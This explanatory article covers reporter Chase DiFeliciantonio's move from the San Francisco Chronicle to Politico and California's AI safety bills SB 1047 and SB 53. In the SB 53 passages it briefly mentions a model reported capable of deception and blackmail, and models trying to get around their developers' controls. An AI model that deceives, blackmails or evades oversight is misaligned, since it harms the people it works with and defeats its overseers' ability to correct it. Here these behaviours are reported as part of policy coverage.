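# Chase DiFeliciantonio: from San Francisco technology reporting to California AI policy at Politico

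## Early reporting and the technology beat at the San Francisco Chronicle

Chase DiFeliciantonio, a California journalist, worked at the San Francisco Chronicle for about five years, first covering business and labor and later technology. In February 2025, Politico hired him to cover artificial intelligence and automation policy in California.

That assignment matters outside California. Most of the world's leading AI companies are based in the state, and *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) notes that its laws on issues such as carbon emissions and digital privacy have long influenced the rest of the country. In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, when Congress had passed nothing comparable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a successor, SB 53, a year later. The fight over SB 1047 took place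 during DiFeliciantonio's last year at the Chronicle.

*Politico hires DiFeliciantonio to cover AI policy in California* (Roush, 2025), a short notice on a business journalism website, is the main source for DiFeliciantonio's earlier career. He is a fifth-generation San Franciscan and a graduate of Loyola University Chicago. He covered legal and business news at the Daily Journal, a California newspaper for lawyers, and at the North Bay Business Journal, which follows companies in the counties north of San Francisco. He joined the Chronicle in early 2020.

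### From the city's recovery to AI

At the Chronicle, DiFeliciantonio first covered business, labor and San Francisco's recovery from the pandemic. By the time he left, he was covering technology, particularly how AI was changing the city and the region. Roush does not say when his beat changed, but the shift was well under way by the first half of 2024. Prowly's *Chase DiFeliciantonio*, an undated profile in a commercial database of journalists' contact details, lists the headlines and opening lines of 21 stories, most of them evidently from those months. Sixteen are about AI; the others are about the city budget, the closure of the Macy's store in Union Square, a possible merger of two business groups, a Senate hearing on child safety online and a rare book fair. Such databases can credit stories to the wrong reporter, but at least one entry matches word for word the opening of an article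 published under his name.

The two beats overlapped a good deal. The budget stories dealt partly with the city's ailing downtown. San Francisco faced a two-year shortfall of nearly $800 million, largely because of rising costs, weak tax revenue and the slow return of tourists. AI companies were potential tenants and taxpayers, and Bay Area cities were competing for them. DiFeliciantonio compared San Francisco's approach with that of San Jose, which was courting startups, and reported that the utility Pacific Gas and Electric would help pay for an AI startup incubator in downtown San Jose.

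DiFeliciantonio also continued to cover labor. When the software company Intuit announced layoffs in the summer of 2024 while shifting toward AI, he reported from regulatory filings that it would cut 384 jobs at its Mountain View headquarters and 215 in San Diego, starting in September. Such filings show how many jobs a company is cutting and when, but they are weak evidence that AI has taken over the work, since a company can also cut staff to pay for new investment. Around the same time, he covered a talk by Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, who said that no technology in history had reduced net employment but conceded that the adjustment often takes a long time.

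The Chronicle also covered government use of AI. One story asked why San Francisco, where ChatGPT was born, had not fully embraced the technology. Northeastern University School of Law's *ChatGPT Was Born in San Francisco*, a short item about the story, does not name the reporter. It quotes Beth Noveck, a professor there who studies technology in government, as saying that generative AI was at the very least "like a really good word processor." Prowly does list a story under DiFeliciantonio's name about whether AI could help fix California's unemployment office, which is notoriously hard to reach. It opens with Cheryl Guess, an event planner in Palm Springs who lost her job and then waited months for benefits because of a dispute with her former employer. She appealed and won, but by then nearly two years had passed, her money had run out, and she had gone to live with her daughter in Oregon.

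The fullest example of his work in this period is also the closest to policy. According to the California Government Operations Agency's *California releases GenAI guidelines* (2024), the state published rules on March 21, 2024, for departments that want to buy generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or video. Newsom had called for them in an executive order the year before. Two days later, DiFeliciantonio's *Guidelines set for state agencies in using AI* (2024) explained what departments would have to do. Each must put a senior person, usually its chief information officer, in charge of monitoring AI purchases, including "incidental" ones, where the AI comes as part of another product. A department that sets out to buy AI must first identify a need, talk to the employees who would use the tool, write up the risks and benefits, and test the model for bias and inaccuracy.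 It also needs a team to keep monitoring how staff use the system and report back to the state's Department of Technology.

Amy Tong, the state secretary of government operations, told DiFeliciantonio that the final decision stays with the individual agency. Tong and Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said the purpose was to get the right technology, not to build a mechanism for saying no. Porat worried about spending money on a contract that "maybe doesn't deliver."

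The hard part was safety testing of AI models, which a White House official had described to the Chronicle earlier that year as still an emerging field. Porat did not want every agency to have to do it, so his plan was to collect testing and safety data from the companies during the purchase. California could request that data as a customer, but it had no power to make developers test their models. Kohler and Klaus note that many companies had promised to test models before release, but no law required it. In the same passage, DiFeliciantonio mentioned SB 1047, a bill on safety testing before release by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco.

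### What SB 1047 would have done

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. That month, Semafor asked him why companies that already feared lawsuits needed a new law. He replied that nobody outside the companies knew exactly what they were doing, that some labs took safety less seriously than others, and that good behavior needed a standard behind it.

The bill covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which take very large amounts of computing power to train. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), which argues for the bill, gives the thresholds as they stood in August. A model came under the bill only if it cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any model then known. The bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based.

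Such a developer would have had to publish and follow a written safety and security protocol, keep the ability to shut down any model still under its control, and pay for a yearly outside audit. Its main duty was to guard against catastrophe, defined in the bill as a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage. In mid-August, Wiener's bill still required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause such harm, but the version that passed at the end of the month required "reasonable care." Kohler and Klaus think this change made the bill less novel than either side acknowledged, because tort law, the common law that lets people sue over injuries, already requires companies to take reasonable care that their products do no harm. On their reading, SB 1047 mostly spelled out what that duty meant for AI and let the state act before anyone was hurt.

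Anthropic, the AI company closest to supporting the bill, disagreed with Wiener about enforcement before any harm had occurred. It wanted developers to write safety plans as they saw fit and to share liability if a catastrophe followed and a poor plan had contributed to it. Wiener liked most of the company's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement in advance. His reluctance is understandable, because liability deters a company that expects to survive a disaster and be able to pay for it, and after a mass-casualty disaster a company might not do either.

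Other opponents objected to having a state law at all. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security issue and should be left to the federal government. Wiener said that he too would prefer one strong federal law, but that Congress had barely regulated technology in decades. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, called the bill premature because the science of AI safety was in its infancy. Her objection has some merit, since an auditor needs an agreed practice to audit against, and critics feared that the law would lock in a bad one. Lovely replies that the companies did not apply the same caution to building more powerful systems. Critics also complained that the bill ignored existing problems such as disinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Its supporters answered that other bills could address those, and that the testing and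 safety planning requirements only turned into law what most developers had promised the White House in 2023 and an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

### The bill reaches the technology beat

The bill was a local story for a technology reporter in San Francisco. Its author represented the city, and many of the people it alarmed worked there or a short drive south. One of them was Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. DiFeliciantonio covered Andreessen's attack on state regulation in a story that Prowly lists next to one on Apple's June 2024 developer conference.

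At an event at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, the institute's co-director, Fei-Fei Li, asked Andreessen about "troubling bills on our state Senate floor," which DiFeliciantonio took as a likely reference to Wiener's bill. Andreessen responded with heated warnings against government regulation of AI, and the story noted the stark contrast with the moderate tone of the rest of the day. Li's question was not neutral. By mid-August she had published an opinion article in Fortune against SB 1047, predicting that its shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI. Lovely adds that Andreessen Horowitz had recently invested in her startup, which the article did not disclose. The investment does not make her wrong about open source, but readers of the Stanford exchange were hearing from one side of the dispute.

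The other side presented its arguments that summer at Y Combinator, the San Francisco startup incubator. The Chronicle's report of the event survives as *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, which GovTech republished under license without a byline. Prowly lists a different GovTech reprint among DiFeliciantonio's stories, which suggests that DiFeliciantonio may have written this one too but does not confirm it.

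Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, had written a month earlier that the bill would have "an intense chilling effect for AI in California." He invited Wiener anyway, along with Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, an antitrust official at the Justice Department. Tan sat in the front row while Wiener spoke, and the two did not debate.

The sharpest criticism came from a surprise speaker, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain. Ng compared the bill to a rule requiring makers of electric motors to ensure that nobody uses their motors illegally. Faced with such a rule, he said, "I would stop making electric motors." He had already made a related argument at Stanford on May 30, when he urged governments to regulate AI one application at a time, according to the Daily Journal's *Tension between regulators, AI industry on display at Stanford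 event* (2024).

The comparison suits a general-purpose tool whose maker cannot see what customers do with it, but it fits SB 1047 less well. The bill held developers responsible only for catastrophic illegal uses, and its text stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The underlying disagreement is about where the danger lies. If it arises only when someone builds a particular product, Ng's approach addresses it at the right point. But a model that could by itself help a user design a biological weapon would be dangerous before anyone had built an application, so a rule that applied only once an application existed would come too late.

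Open-source models made this harder because a company cannot recall a model once it has released it for anyone to download and alter. Andreessen Horowitz argued that firms such as Meta would stop releasing models if they could be held responsible for what others did with them. Wiener told the audience that he did not want to shut down open source. He said a developer need not ensure that a model can be shut down "if the model is no longer in your possession." He had also accepted amendments to limit a developer's liability once someone else had significantly changed the model. These provisions did not remove the developer's duty to take precautions before release, which is a heavier burden for a company that cannot fix mistakes afterward.

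Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Omniscience AI, asked whether the bill might keep new models out of California, as he said regulation had done in Europe. Meta had announced that it would withhold future models from the European Union because of the rules there. Wiener thought this was unlikely in California because his bill was much narrower than the European law. Khan would not comment on the bill but said openness in AI was worth protecting when building a model from scratch cost billions of dollars.

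Asked afterwards whether Wiener had changed his mind, Tan said no. He still expected the bill to make it harder for founders to build AI tools through Y Combinator. Hardly any young startup trains a model large enough to meet the bill's $100 million threshold, so the bill would not have applied to Tan's founders directly. But many startups build on models that larger companies give away, and they stood to lose if Meta became more cautious. Nobody in the room could test the prediction that Meta would hold back.

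Nobody tested it later either. The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August with votes from both parties, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He endorsed the bill's safety goals but concluded that the state needed a different approach. He announced a new effort to draft AI guardrails and promised to keep working with lawmakers. In December, Brice (2024) described Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against the bill as a "winning crusade" in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. By then, Casado, a partner at the firm, was saying he no longer wanted to drive the conversation about regulating AI.

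## The move to Politico and coverage of AI law in Sacramento

On February 26, 2025, five months after the SB 1047 veto, Roush reported that Politico had hired DiFeliciantonio. Politico specializes in politics and government, and on his new beat, AI and automation policy, he moved from covering AI's effects on the Bay Area to covering the state's response.

Politico had advertised for a reporter on the same beat the previous December. According to *Politico seeks a California AI and automation reporter* (Roush, 2024), the reporter would cover debates over deepfakes, AI safety, content moderation, data use and labor, and follow AI policy elsewhere. Politico warned applicants that the beat could be "cutthroat" and asked for familiarity with California politics. The advertised salary in Sacramento was $85,000 to $115,000 a year. DiFeliciantonio's title at Politico matches the one in the advertisement,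 so this was very probably the job he took.

The post was part of a new California technology team of three reporters and an editor, who would work with Politico's technology reporters in Washington, London and Brussels. *Politico seeks a reporter to cover Silicon Valley politics* (Roush, 2024) describes another of the openings, for someone to track which bills companies were lobbying for and which candidates they were supporting.

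On March 10, 2025, Politico named Emma Anderson its California tech editor. She had joined Politico in Europe in 2017 and guided its coverage of elections, trade and agriculture. In the new job, she oversaw AI coverage from California, helped coordinate it with the offices abroad and edited the team's newsletter, California Decoded, according to *Politico names Anderson its California tech editor* (Roush, 2025). Politico later advertised for a temporary editor to lead the technology coverage and edit the newsletter for about six months, until mid-2026.

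### A newsletter for people who work on policy

California Decoded covers how the state makes technology policy and how that policy affects other places. It belongs to Politico Pro, Politico's subscription service for professionals, which markets it as a way to spot developments early and brief stakeholders. In 2016, some government clients were spending more than $10,000 a year on Politico Pro's newsletters and other coverage, according to Fortune (2016). Mediaite's *Politico Names New Editor in Chief Amid Weeks of Industry Intrigue* (2026) reports that Politico Pro lost about $8 million in government subscriptions in 2025, after the Trump administration's DOGE spending cuts. Both figures are for Politico Pro as a whole, not for California Decoded.

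Politico planned the team's coverage for lawmakers, government officials, industry leaders and advocates, so many of its readers also appear in the stories. For example, in the December 10, 2025, edition, *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over*, Katzenberger, Mui and Ventura covered a legislative hearing on AI and copyright. Much of it concerned AB 412, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would make companies disclose certain training data and let copyright holders ask which works were used to train a model.

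The story quotes actors and artists who fear for their livelihoods, as a newspaper story would, but much of the detail is for readers who may have to act on the bill. The bill had stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee, whose chair now wanted a solution. A Berkeley law professor expected courts to strike it down because federal copyright law limits what states can do. OpenAI was the only company to appear; Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had not answered their invitations. The bill's number links to Politico Pro's legislation tracker, and a list of people changing jobs appears further down.

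DiFeliciantonio's Chronicle story about the unemployment office opened with one woman's two-year struggle over her benefits. A city's readers need to see why an agency's use of AI might matter to them, while a lobbyist reading Politico already knows why AB 412 matters and wants to find out where it is stuck.

### From the expert group to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of AI experts and academics to recommend workable guardrails for frontier models. The group released a draft on March 18, 2025, three weeks after news of DiFeliciantonio's hiring. The California Governor's Office, in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), described the draft as an empirical, science-based analysis of the models' capabilities and risks. The final report followed in June. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January, and by July he was working parts of the report into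 the bill.

On July 8, DiFeliciantonio moderated a panel on California's leadership in AI at a conference in Sacramento. Capitol Weekly's *California and AI* (2025) summarizes the discussion, in which the four panelists disagreed about how much the state should do. Andrea Deveau, a technology lobbyist, said there were more than 50 AI bills and that applying them all consistently would be difficult. State Senator Jerry McNerney countered that "regulation drives innovation." Sara Flocks, of the California Federation of Labor Unions, thought the state was already behind. She said that 20 percent of managers were using automated decision-making on workers without oversight, and that 57 percent had been asked whether AI could replace jobs. She blamed AI for graduates' trouble finding work, though the 57 percent figure shows only that employers were interested in replacing people.

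Raissa D'Souza, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, made the remark most relevant to SB 53. She asked for more transparency from AI companies but added that "transparency without accountability won't get us where we need to be," according to *California and AI*, UC Davis' short account of the same panel.

In the keynote, Wiener cited the companies' own findings to show that the risks were real. OpenAI had rated its newest model a medium risk for helping to create weapons, and Anthropic had reported that one of its models was capable of deception and blackmail. Both companies had published those findings voluntarily, and SB 53 was an attempt to require such disclosure.

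### What the law requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was unusual in regulating the companies that develop AI models. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, contrasts it with bills aimed at "deployers," the businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers.

The law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Any company that trains one must publish basic information about it, such as its intended uses. The heavier duties apply only if the company also has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

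A company that large must publish a safety plan explaining how it tests its models for catastrophic risk and what protections it has. The plan has to cover the possibility that a model will try to get around its developer's controls. The company must follow the plan, and if it makes changes, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also release a safety report before it launches a frontier model or updates an existing one.

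The law defines a catastrophic risk as a danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The damage threshold is twice the one in SB 1047. Developers must report serious incidents, which can include dangerously deceptive behavior by a model, to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or sooner if people are in immediate danger.

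The law also protects whistleblowers. Companies may not use internal rules or contracts, including nondisclosure agreements, to stop insiders from reporting safety problems, and the largest must provide an anonymous reporting channel. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million, according to *From veto to victory* (2025), a newsletter from the technology advocacy group Project Liberty. That is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

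The law also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that has little to do with safety. In *What They Are Saying*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as a way to open AI development to more people.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, while SB 53 requires them to publish the precautions they plan to take and follow through on them. A company can comply with a modest plan, but the public can now see what the plan includes.

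### What Wiener gave up

Wiener spent much of the summer trying to win over the companies that had fought his first bill. In July he wrote to major firms, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, to ask for their views. Bloomberg Government reported in *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) that he was still negotiating with opponents in late August, days before a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee that could have ended the bill's chances for the year. The legislature was due to adjourn on September 12.

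In early September, amendments removed the requirement for outside audits and narrowed the bill to the state's biggest technology companies. The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argues that these changes weakened OpenAI's complaint that regulation would stifle innovation.

The bigger loss was the yearly outside audit that SB 1047 would have required. Without it, the state relies mostly on what the companies report about themselves. Employees are the most likely to know if a report is false, so the state has to rely partly on whistleblower protections to expose what an auditor might have caught.

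The change to the revenue threshold is easier to defend. An earlier version of the bill also applied the safety requirements to smaller companies. According to Gizmodo's *California lawmakers once again challenge Newsom's tech ties with AI bill*, the final version requires companies below $500 million in revenue to disclose only high-level safety details, a change the industry had sought. This spares smaller developers paperwork, but revenue is an imperfect measure of danger because a well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before it had much revenue. SB 1047 had used the cost of training instead, which would have covered such a laboratory.

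California lawmakers also weakened a requirement to report hacking incidents, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, which compares SB 53 with a similar bill in New York. New York's lawmakers kept stiffer fines and covered models derived from the most advanced ones. SB 53 also lacks the liability for poor safety plans that Anthropic had proposed in 2024.

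The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate gave final approval the next day, 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. He said, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry." KQED ran a less favorable headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

Most large AI companies did not publicly oppose the bill. Anthropic endorsed it but said it would prefer federal rules. Meta called it "a positive step," and OpenAI welcomed it as a path toward harmony with the federal government, but neither had championed it. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, two trade groups whose members include some of these companies, attacked the bill, as Tech Policy Press noted in *California signed a landmark AI safety law*. A company could therefore stay on good terms with Sacramento while its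 trade group fought the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. The firm's Collin McCune warned that the law "risks squeezing out startups" and would entrench the biggest companies. The $500 million revenue threshold weakens much of this objection, since few startups come near it. McCune also argued that Washington should govern a national market, a stronger point that Anthropic partly agreed with. But an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI had failed earlier in 2025, and no federal safety law was ready to replace state ones.

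### DiFeliciantonio's account of the negotiations

DiFeliciantonio described these talks in *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (2025). An online bibliography dates the article April 10, 2025, almost six months before the law was signed. Someone most likely swapped the day and the month, which would make the date October 4, five days after the signing.

According to the AI-generated abstract in that bibliography, the article describes long negotiations among lawmakers, industry leaders and academics that relied heavily on the expert group's recommendations. Anthropic supported the final draft. Other large companies and venture capital firms lobbied successfully to remove the outside audits and raise the revenue threshold. The abstract also attributes the bill's pace to the political reasons Newsom and Wiener both had to finish before the coming state and federal elections.

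Other reporting supports the points about Anthropic, the audits and the threshold. The point about elections is less certain, because motives are hard to document and a machine-written summary can easily turn a reporter's careful suggestion into a statement of fact. Project Liberty's October 14 newsletter also describes Wiener and Newsom as ambitious politicians eager to declare victory, but this may not be independent support. The same passage cites "in-depth reporting by POLITICO" on the bill's "shifting political and business alliances, behind-the-scenes blow-ups and last-minute interventions." The newsletter does not name the reporter, but the description and timing fit DiFeliciantonio's article.

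Politico published other stories on SB 53 and the companies lobbying over it. A mid-August story reported that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties in the past year. Transformer and Gizmodo drew on this coverage without naming a reporter, so it is unclear how much of it DiFeliciantonio wrote.

### After the signing

By December 2025, the main threat to California's AI laws came from Washington. In the edition that covered the copyright hearing, Katzenberger and colleagues reported that President Donald Trump had announced an executive order to end the states' role in regulating AI. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said at a technology conference that week that he would also like broader federal rules, because city or state rules could drive people elsewhere.

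California kept legislating anyway. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills setting up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, a year after lawmakers removed audits from SB 53. Later that month, he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Around the start of December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development, which CBS News likened to "speed limits" in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

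It is unclear whether DiFeliciantonio was still on the beat for any of this. The latest confirmation of his post is the December 10, 2025 newsletter. He had no byline on that edition, but its contact list still included him as Politico's AI and automation reporter.
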